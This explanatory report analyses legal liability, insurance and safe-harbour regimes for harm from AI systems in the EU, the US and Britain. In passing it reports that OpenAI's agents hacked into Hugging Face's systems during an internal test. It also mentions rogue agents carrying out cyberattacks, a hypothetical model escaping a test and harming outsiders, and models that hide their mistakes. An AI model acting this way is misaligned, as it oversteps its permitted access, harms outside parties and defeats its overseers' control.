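Weil's punitive damages have the same weakness, because someone must first prove who caused the minor accident. A regulator only needs to show that a practice raises the risk, but that also takes data. Bengio and colleagues report that there is still limited systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime.

Liability gives a firm less reason to spend on safety when damages come years later. A firm that discounts future costs at 10% a year treats a dollar of damages due in ten years as about 39 cents today. By then, its managers may have left and the firm may no longer exist. Character.AI's platform had been active for about four years when the company went bankrupt. A safety rule applies immediately, which supports Shavell's case for regulation when harm takes years to appear. If minor accidents happen early, punitive damages could make the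 firm pay sooner.

**Small losses to many people.** If a faulty assistant costs two million people $20 each, the total is $40 million, but no one will sue over $20. Victims can sometimes sue together, although many consumer contracts forbid it. A regulator or a state attorney general is likely to do better than private lawsuits because either can act for everyone at once. Punitive damages could make a small claim worth bringing, but under Weil's proposal they would apply only if the fault also revealed a much larger danger.

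### Overcaution and the medical implant study

Liability can also make firms too cautious. Suppose a new AI medical assistant would bring society $300 million in benefits and cause $100 million in expected harm. Its developer can earn only $80 million from it, because many of the benefits go to patients who pay nothing. A developer that must pay for all the harm will not release the assistant, even though releasing it would leave society $200 million better off. Large punitive damages increase this danger if courts overestimate the risk of catastrophe.

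Medical implants provide some evidence of how suppliers respond to liability when the manufacturer is judgment-proof. Vitek, a small Texan maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of its implants broke down inside patients. The patients then sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending itself. It and other large suppliers soon stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

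In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) compared implants with other medical technologies before and after this rise in suppliers' legal risk. They found a large fall in implant innovation but no significant effect on patents for the polymers. The suppliers could keep inventing materials for other markets, while implant makers lost materials they could not easily replace. However, patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, and some implants that nobody developed might have been unsafe.

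In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets most suppliers of materials and parts for medical implants get out of lawsuits over those implants early. A supplier loses the protection if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material did not meet the agreed specifications. The Act removed much of the legal risk, but not every supplier fully returned to the market. Years later, DuPont still told customers in its standard warnings not to use its materials in implants without a written contract allowing it.

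A later study, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, gives a more mixed picture of liability. It examines lawsuits against leading medical device firms. Both the sued firms and their competitors became less likely to launch new products in the types of device that attracted lawsuits. But patenting did not slow down, and the lawsuits appeared to lead firms to develop safer devices. The drop in launches may therefore be partly a drawback of liability and partly a sign that it is working.

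Like DuPont, an AI developer could refuse to supply hospitals or banks if the legal risk outweighed what it earned from them. But DuPont had no control over the design of a jaw implant, whereas a developer shapes how its model behaves in every product built on it. The implant case therefore supports protecting chip makers from liability, since their position is closest to DuPont's, much more than it supports protecting developers.

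## Who can be held liable for harm from AI systems

An injured person who wants compensation has to show that the law covers the loss, that a particular firm is responsible, and that the firm's product or conduct caused the harm. The EU has rewritten its rules on these points to account for software. American courts are applying older law to chatbots case by case, and Britain is still deciding what to change.

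### The EU's new product liability law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put it into effect, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a state is late, a victim there generally cannot use the directive itself against a private company. National courts would have to interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim might have a claim against the state.

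The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December, while the 1985 law still covers older ones, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A substantially modified product counts as new from the moment of the change, so an update can bring an old product under the new rules. Developers release new models every few months, so the new rules should cover most AI systems in use fairly soon.

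The 1985 law left it unclear whether software was a product. The directive states that it is, and lists AI systems as one example. This applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or the supplier's computers, and whether or not the customer pays, as long as the firm supplies it in the course of business.

Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. An AI developer could argue that a chatbot's harmful health tip is also just information. A court will have to settle the question, but the argument looks weak because a chatbot's answer, unlike a newspaper's fixed text, is something the software does when it runs. The directive's preamble also states that a firm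 whose product can develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm this causes.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, including some kinds of misuse, and whether it can keep learning after release. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. The disclaimers that Pandit and colleagues found in the terms of six chatbots would therefore offer little protection against an injury claim.

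This test makes the liability less strict than it sounds, since a court still has to decide how safe a chatbot should have been. A claimant could point to the wide gaps between models in Gray Swan's tests, but would need further evidence, because a safer rival does not by itself prove a defect. Firms will pay for most of the harm their systems cause if courts find defects readily, but the rule will work more like negligence if courts demand a lot of proof.

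Manufacturers also have a defence for flaws that nobody could have discovered. This is judged against the most advanced scientific knowledge available anywhere, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. If the developer still controls the software after launch, later discoveries can also count, and the defence could end if outside researchers publish the flaw a year later. Member states may remove the defence for particular types of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

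### Help with evidence

Someone injured by an AI system rarely has the records that would explain what went wrong. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the firm to present technical material in an understandable form, but it must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

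The claimant normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. In five situations the court presumes part of this, and the firm may try to prove the opposite.

| What the claimant can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The firm did not disclose evidence it had to disclose | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
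| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | A defect |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for AI. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and a claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the system works. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that a fault in a chatbot caused an injury. A national court that normally demands near-certainty would reject the claim, but under the directive it could presume that the fault caused the injury, and the firm would have to disprove it.

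The provision in the second row gives firms a financial reason to follow safety rules, because breaking one makes them easier to sue. For example, a system that lacks legally required logs is presumed defective. But claimants can use only rules that already apply, and they have fewer to cite for now because the EU has delayed a core part of the AI Act.

### Which firms in the chain are liable

A victim can sue the manufacturer of the finished product and that of a defective component. An integrator that builds an assistant is its manufacturer, and the developer of the underlying model is a component manufacturer. A firm that puts its own name on the product also counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade press, points out that this includes companies that sell an AI agent under their own brand. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can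 also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

When several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. This helps if the integrator is a small firm that cannot pay. It also leaves AI developers more exposed to liability than DuPont was in the implant cases. A developer can still avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the integrator's design or instructions, such as a decision to let the assistant make large payments without approval.

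Under the directive, a firm that substantially modifies a product, outside the original manufacturer's control, becomes a manufacturer itself. It can avoid liability by proving that the harm came from a part it did not change. That will be hard for an integrator that has retrained a model, since nobody can cleanly separate its work from the developer's. The developer may be liable too, because modifications that the original manufacturer authorises count as within its control. These could well include retraining through a service that the developer sells for that purpose.

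Control also determines liability for changes after the sale. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that its software updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. An integrator that consents to the developer's updates is responsible for those too, so it has a stronger reason to insist on a fixed version of the model or advance warning of changes.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects and the original makers are not. The exemption ends if the makers charge for the software or collect personal data for purposes other than improving its security or compatibility. It is less clear how courts will treat a developer that gives a model away to attract customers for its paid services.

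After paying a victim, a firm can try to recover the money from other liable firms. National law governs these claims, and the directive expressly allows an integrator to waive them only when the software component comes from a small company. A developer's liability cap may therefore still affect how the firms divide the cost, although it does not affect the victim.

### Losses outside the directive, and the attempt to cover them

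Only people can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- loss of data that the owner does not use for work

Purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination do not count by themselves. Victims have to use other laws for those.

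Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under the directive after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, because it is a company and its datasets were for professional use. OpenAI was also running an internal test, and a firm is not liable under the directive if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped with some of these cases. It dealt with claims under national fault-based liability laws. Companies can bring such claims, which can cover financial loss or discrimination, depending on the country. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's proven fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. But claimants would still have had to prove the fault, and the proposal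 would not have created a right to compensation where national law gave none.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026, the parties that usually support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, for the Socialists, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, saying people would call the charger "cheap, dangerous junk" and expect the manufacturer to pay.

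The EU's product liability directive already treats an AI system much like a phone charger, so comparing the two is a poor argument for a new law. Van Sparrentak makes a better argument when she calls for a law that covers testing and development, because the Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap there. Reviving the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022 would only partly fill that gap.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models, including by fining developers, since 2 August 2026. A fine may deter developers as effectively as damages would, but it does not compensate victims.

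The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. Uuk names Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of the European Parliament, among those who see gaps in the law after the recent incidents.

### American courts: product, service or speech

In the United States, most claims for injury depend on state law. To win a product liability claim over a design, a claimant usually has to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous, and many states require evidence of a practical, safer alternative. Claimants can instead try to prove negligence. American claimants have broad access to the other side's documents before trial, an advantage that the EU is only now partly matching.

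A product liability claim fails at the start if a court decides that the AI system is a service or a collection of ideas rather than a product. In a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University found that courts had classified the same gambling app as a product in one state but not in another. She adds that even when AI counts as a product, the usual tests for a defect suit it poorly, because they assess a product's fixed condition and AI systems exhibit behaviour.

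**Garcia v. Character Technologies.** Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction may be hard to apply at trial, since a chatbot's design affects people mainly through what the chatbot tells them.

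Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech also covered its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Conway was not prepared to decide at that stage that the output was speech. She also let Garcia proceed against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app. This is an early sign that liability in the United States can extend beyond an app's developer to its suppliers.

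Conway assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and the ruling does not bind other courts. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before he killed himself, sued OpenAI in a California court (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They claimed that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI had failed to warn of its dangers and had been negligent. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

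In a post on its website, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to start from the facts and to treat private matters with care in court. It also wrote that the family's complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and that it had given this context to the court under seal.

The same facts about misuse could lead to different results in different places. Under the EU directive, courts consider foreseeable misuse when deciding whether a product is defective, and the preamble mentions children's behaviour in particular. American law also takes foreseeable misuse into account, but the details vary by state, and a jury often decides whether a user's conduct should reduce or defeat the claim.

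**Platform immunity.** Section 230, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It is the main reason social media companies are rarely held liable for what their users post. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so its developer will struggle to argue that they came from somebody else. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have both said that it does not cover generative AI. However, OpenAI raised Section 230 in the Raine case. The defence is more plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page.

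Developers have had more success when the harm is a false statement. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the claim, ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and the host could not show that he had lost anything. Even with such warnings, a false accusation that readers believed would be much harder for a developer to defend.

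### State lawsuits and proposals in Congress

State governments can also sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

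The states alleging that OpenAI misled the public have an easier task than the families, because a state can generally win a deception case without proving that the product caused a particular person's injury. However, penalties often go to the state rather than to victims, and a company could respond by making more modest claims about its product without making it safer.

Members of Congress have proposed several federal liability laws. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would settle the argument about classification by declaring AI systems to be products. People could sue a developer in federal court for a defective design, missing warnings or a broken promise about the product. A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would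 stop developers from using contracts to escape liability. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, which the EU directive leaves out.

In September 2026 a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses the models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they argued this would give companies more incentive to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability could influence managers even if their firm is too poor to pay damages, because they could go to prison. It could also make them too cautious if the law did not define the offence clearly.

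Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat published a draft bill in October to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports. A framework limited to such models would cover only a few large developers and would not obviously help a family like the Raines.

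### Britain's existing law and the proposed reform

British law already has strict liability for defective products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which was based on the EU's 1985 directive. The Act covers goods and electricity, so it probably does not cover software that a customer downloads or uses over the internet. Someone injured by a chatbot would normally have to prove negligence or, if they had a contract with the firm, sue for breach of contract.

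According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group with government backing, concluded that English common law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. Courts would extend existing principles case by case. This avoids committing to fixed rules for a technology that may soon change, but somebody has to pay for the first lawsuits, and firms cannot know in advance what the courts will decide.

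An employer is liable for the negligence of its employees at work. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* explains that, under the Taskforce's draft statement, this rule does not apply to an AI system because the system is not a legal person. If a clerk carelessly gives a customer dangerous advice, the employer is liable even if it did nothing wrong itself. If an AI assistant replaces the clerk and gives the same advice, the customer has to find a careless person or firm behind it, such as a manager who skipped the tests.

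*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. The committee wants those best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it, as economists who study accident law also recommend.

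The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. Its web page *Product liability* lists provisional proposals that would bring British law close to the EU directive. Software and AI systems would count as products however the customer received them, and so would the design features of social media platforms. People could also claim for destroyed data, and a new framework would cover psychiatric harm.

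The Law Commission seems more cautious than the EU about easing the burden of proof. It proposes a presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism", but only in cases with "exceptional" difficulties of proof. It would keep the existing defences, including the one for flaws nobody could have discovered, but change them for digital products. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. Parliament would then have to pass a law, so a British developer is unlikely to face the new rules before 2028.

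### Who pays when the bank's assistant causes harm

Suppose a customer in serious debt tells a bank's AI assistant that he is in despair. Its replies are so bad that he has a breakdown and needs medical treatment. In another case, the assistant sends 20,000 euros from a customer's account to a stranger without the customer's approval.

| | The customer is injured | The customer only loses money |
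|---|---|---|
| EU | The bank, the software company or the developer, if the assistant or its model was defective | Usually the bank |
| United States | Any firm that was negligent, and possibly the software company and the developer under product liability | Usually the bank |
| Britain | Any firm that was negligent | Usually the bank |

In the EU, the injured customer would have to show that the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that it caused the breakdown, though the presumptions could help. The bank might argue that it provides a banking service, not a product, but it would have put its own name on the software. An American customer might have an easier claim against the software company than against the bank, because product liability usually does not cover services. In Britain, the customer would need to show that one of the firms had been careless.

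The customer who lost money has a simpler claim. In all three places, payment laws generally require a bank to refund most or all of a payment the customer did not authorise. A customer who approves a payment after wrong advice from the assistant is in a weaker position and may have to rely on the contract or on negligence. A Canadian case suggests how a common-law court might respond. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

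Liability may differ if the agent belongs to the customer. ActuIA reports that on 13 October 2026 the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. The customer would then have to seek compensation from the agent's supplier, but the EU directive does not cover lost money.

Even if a fault in the model caused both harms, the developer could owe very different amounts for each. Suppose the developer's contract with the software company caps damages at one year's fees, or 1,200 euros. The bank refunds the 20,000 euros and claims it from the software company, which can recover at most 1,200 euros from the developer. If an EU court awards the injured customer 200,000 euros, he can collect all of it from the developer despite the cap.

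## How insurers and safe-harbour laws turn liability into specific requirements

When a court orders a developer to pay an injured customer 200,000 euros, other developers learn that such injuries are expensive, but not which tests or filters would have kept that developer out of court. Under a duty to take "reasonable care", a judge or jury decides those details later. Insurers can specify precautions sooner by making them a condition of cover. Legislators can also set a standard in advance through a safe harbour, a law that protects firms from some or all liability if they meet it.

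### How an insurer sets prices and conditions

To price a policy, an insurer starts with the expected loss. If one in 1,000 similar firms loses 2 million euros in a typical year, that comes to 2,000 euros per firm. The insurer adds its running costs, some profit and the cost of the capital it keeps for bad years, then adjusts the price for each applicant. A bank that lets its AI assistant make large payments without staff approval might pay 4,000 euros a year, while a bank whose staff approve them might pay 1,500. The first bank could save 2,500 euros a year by adding an approval step.

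The insurer can also refuse to cover a bank that keeps no record of its assistant's actions, and send an inspector to check. It can require the bank to pay the first 100,000 euros of any loss, so that the bank still gains by avoiding accidents. Without such terms, insurance weakens the incentive to be careful that liability creates, because a firm that pays the same premium however it behaves saves little by being careful. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

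An insurer needs claims data from many firms, some with an approval step and some without, to know how much the step reduces losses. Car insurers have millions of claims to study, but AI insurers have only a few years of claims, involving models that developers replace every few months. Without enough data, AI insurers can test systems themselves, charge extra for the uncertainty or stay out of the market.

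Unpredictable courts make insurance even harder to price. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) blames uncertainty about liability for an American insurance crisis in the 1980s. Vaccine and aeroplane makers, day-care providers and town governments could not afford cover or could not get it at all.

### One fault and a thousand claims

Besides good data, an insurer needs its customers' losses to be largely independent, so that premiums from the many firms with small losses in a given year can cover the large losses of the few. But thousands of firms that build on the same AI model may all have large losses in the same year.

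Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 2 million euros in a given year. Capital costs the insurer a net 5% a year after investment returns.

| | Each firm's fault is its own | All firms share one faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Average total loss per year | 2 million euros | 2 million euros |
| A very bad year | Six or more claims, about once in 1,700 years | 1,000 claims, once in 1,000 years |
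| Capital the insurer keeps | 10 million euros, enough for five claims | 2 billion euros, enough for every claim |
| Cost of that capital per firm | 500 euros | 100,000 euros |
| Premium before running costs and profit | 2,500 euros | 102,000 euros |

No firm would pay 102,000 euros a year to avoid an average loss of 2,000. The example exaggerates the problem, since a large insurer can use the same capital to back earthquake and shipping policies, and the firms' own filters and permissions would protect some of them from a fault in the model. But shared software does sometimes fail at many firms at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in a day. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that this cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of it.

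An insurer with many customers on one model can also test a fix once for all of them. In the earlier example, deployers would not pay enough for the developer's 400,000-euro fix because they were only 30% confident that it worked. If the insurer tested the fix and found that it worked, it could cut all 1,000 premiums by 1,000 euros. The developer could then raise its price by 700 euros per deployer and make the fix at a profit.

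### AI cover in 2026

Most businesses have a general liability policy, which pays if they injure someone or damage property. Insurance Business' *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) reports that most insurers' policies don't mention AI, so a firm may not find out whether it is covered until after an accident.

American insurers are preparing to exclude generative AI from liability cover. Many use standard policy wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk, and in January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for it. As Jergler explains in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The other two remove only parts of this cover.

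By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed to use these exclusions or their own versions, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. By mid-2026, a review of state filings had found 2,369 records of such exclusions in 49 states. Despite the article's title, these are filings rather than policies, so they mainly show what insurers may do. A lawyer told Jergler in July that actual use would become clear only as customers renewed their policies.

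An exclusion can apply even when AI played a small part. Rosanes describes a company that uses AI to investigate a workplace accident, gets a poor recommendation and then has another injury. The insurer might refuse to pay because the loss "arose from" generative AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions, as Saini reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). His concern is reasonable, although brokers earn money by arranging cover. Without cover, a rich firm has more reason to be careful, but a poor one may leave its victims unpaid, and neither gets advice from an insurer about what to fix.

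Specialist insurers are starting to fill this gap. Armilla (2026) sells AI liability cover backed by underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. In January it raised its limit to $25 million per organisation, though it pays at most $5 million per model. The cover includes AI agents' mistakes, defamation, leaks of private data and damage to other people's property. These limits may be enough for a bank whose assistant misdirects some payments, but $25 million would cover only 0.25% of a $10 billion accident.

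Other insurers have made smaller additions. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC has added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy. In November, Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents, according to *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Insurance Business, 2026).

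Deciding which policy should pay is also difficult. In a joint product from Armilla and the insurer Chaucer, the cyber policy covers breaches, and the AI policy covers a model's bad behaviour where, in Armilla's words, "no cyber event has occurred". An incident like the Hugging Face break-in would be both a breach and bad behaviour by a model, because the agents misbehaved by hacking.

Some newer companies supply detailed requirements along with insurance. Fortune (2025) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) set out to combine insurance with audits and certification for AI agents. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Unlike most sellers of safety software,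 Harbor would lose its own money when its monitoring failed.

### Nuclear power and compulsory cover

In the 1950s, American insurers would cover a nuclear reactor for at most $60 million, far less than a serious accident could cost, and power companies did not want to build reactors on those terms. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy all the private cover available. It added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at the sum of the two.

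Congress later replaced the government's share with a pool that the operators fund. Each large reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must pay up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. With about 95 reactors, that makes roughly $16 billion available. Operators owe nothing beyond the cap, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation. In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

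Nuclear operators pay into the pool only after an accident, so billions of dollars don't have to sit idle. The pool also gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. After the accident, the operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. Their shared property insurer charges less for plants that do well in those inspections.

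However, the liability cap subsidizes nuclear operators, who bear only a small part of the harm their own accidents cause to others. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) valued the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor, while Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) recalculated it as about $2 million. This tenfold difference, despite decades of engineering studies, suggests that any similar estimate for AI would be very rough.

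Cristian Trout proposed a similar system for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to insure against them. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance has a similar aim. Trout now works at AIUC, which could gain from such a law.

There are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, so five of them would each have to promise about $3 billion to match the nuclear pool, and some could not pay that. It is also harder to tell which model helped a fraudster than which reactor leaked.

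*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a more modest proposal. Governments would require explicit insurance cover for AI risks from leading AI companies that sell to them, and would decide quickly whether to allow the exclusions insurers have requested. This would need no new liability law, but the insurance requirement would not apply to developers that don't want government contracts.

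### Whether insurers make firms safer

Fuel tanks provide some of the best evidence that insurers can reduce harm. In Michigan, a state fund paid to clean up leaks from underground tanks and did not charge riskier stations more. When the fund closed, owners had to turn to private insurers, which based their prices on each tank's risk. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%.

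Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found the opposite for cars in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*. When American states made insurance compulsory, more drivers bought it and more people died on the roads. The likely reason for the difference is that insurers can check a tank's age and design but not how carefully someone drives.

AI falls between the two. An insurer can easily check an assistant's permissions and logs, but cannot as easily judge whether the underlying model hides its mistakes.

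Insurers may also demand little of their customers until losses occur. Cyber insurers asked for little for years, but after ransomware attacks became expensive around 2020, many began to refuse firms that protected important accounts with only a password. AI insurers could learn from frequent small accidents in the same way, but they would have no claims to learn from for a catastrophe that has never happened.

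### Immunity, presumptions and caps

Safe harbours do not need loss data, because the law names the standard or the body that sets it. They differ in how much they limit victims' claims. With full immunity, a claim fails even if the firm was careless. With a rebuttable presumption of due care, the court assumes the firm was careful unless the victim proves otherwise. With a cap on damages, the victim can win but recover only a limited sum.

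Suppose a certifier has missed a fault in a developer's model. The fault has a 2% chance each year of causing $200 million of harm, and fixing it would cost $1 million a year. Without a safe harbour, a court would find the developer negligent, and the developer could afford to pay the damages.

| Protection | Average compensation after the accident | Yearly saving from the fix | Does the developer make it? |
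|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $4 million | Yes |
| A presumption that halves victims' chance of winning | $100 million | $2 million | Yes |
| A cap of $20 million | $20 million | $0.4 million | No |
| Full immunity | Nothing | Nothing | No |

A presumption therefore preserves some reason to go beyond the certificate. A cap preserves it for small accidents but not for large ones.

Since 2018, an Ohio cybersecurity law has given businesses a complete defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised security framework, such as the one from NIST. The requirements are lighter for small firms than for large ones. Firms have a year to catch up when a framework changes, which keeps the standard current. The law narrows the legal dispute, but because no official approves a firm's security in advance, a firm that suffers a breach must still prove in court that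 it "reasonably" followed the framework. The law also relies on detailed, widely accepted standards, which AI safety still lacks.

**Approved medical devices.** *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that he could not sue under state law over its design or labelling, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both. Federal law prohibits states from adding their own safety requirements for such devices, and the Court counted a jury's verdict as a state requirement. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer broke the federal rules.

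The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for this kind of approval. Devices that pass a different review, which took about 20 hours, generally do not get the same protection. An AI safe harbour could similarly offer more protection for a more thorough examination.

A later case shows a danger for products that change often. The FDA had approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, as a change to an earlier product, without new trials in patients. Some of the wires broke, and Medtronic stopped selling them in 2007. A federal judge, citing *Riegel*, dismissed many patients' claims, although Medtronic later paid $268 million to settle. If a certificate for one version of an AI model also protected the next, people harmed by a new fault could have their claims dismissed too.

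### Ball's proposal for private governance

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers and audit the developers every year. A developer that chose to join would be immune from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

The immunity would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from an internal test and harms outsiders, so Hugging Face could still have brought a claim against OpenAI. He also suggests weaker versions for legislators who find full immunity too generous. Immunity could end, or be reduced to a presumption in the developer's favour, when damage exceeds a threshold such as $500 million. Alternatively, developers could get only the presumption for all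 claims.

Ball supports the bargain partly because it would make the standards clearer. Without the bargain, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first standards, in whatever order cases reached them. He also argues that general-purpose AI resembles the telephone network, whose owners are not liable when a fraudster makes a call. But unlike a phone network, a developer's model may write the fraudster's words, and the developer can train it to refuse.

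Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By Ball's figures, victims receive about half of the money that American defendants pay, compared with about 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. This is a good argument for a compensation fund, but his proposal does not include one.

### What happened to the presumption in SB 813

California's SB 813 began as a version of this idea. Ball is a fellow at the bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom. The March 2025 draft gave developers and deployers a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private body had certified the AI system, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

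The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars and deploys them anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee also warns that deployers would avoid looking for dangers, because a firm that knew of none could not have intended the harm. Ball's exception for gross negligence would reduce both problems, but the draft lacked one.

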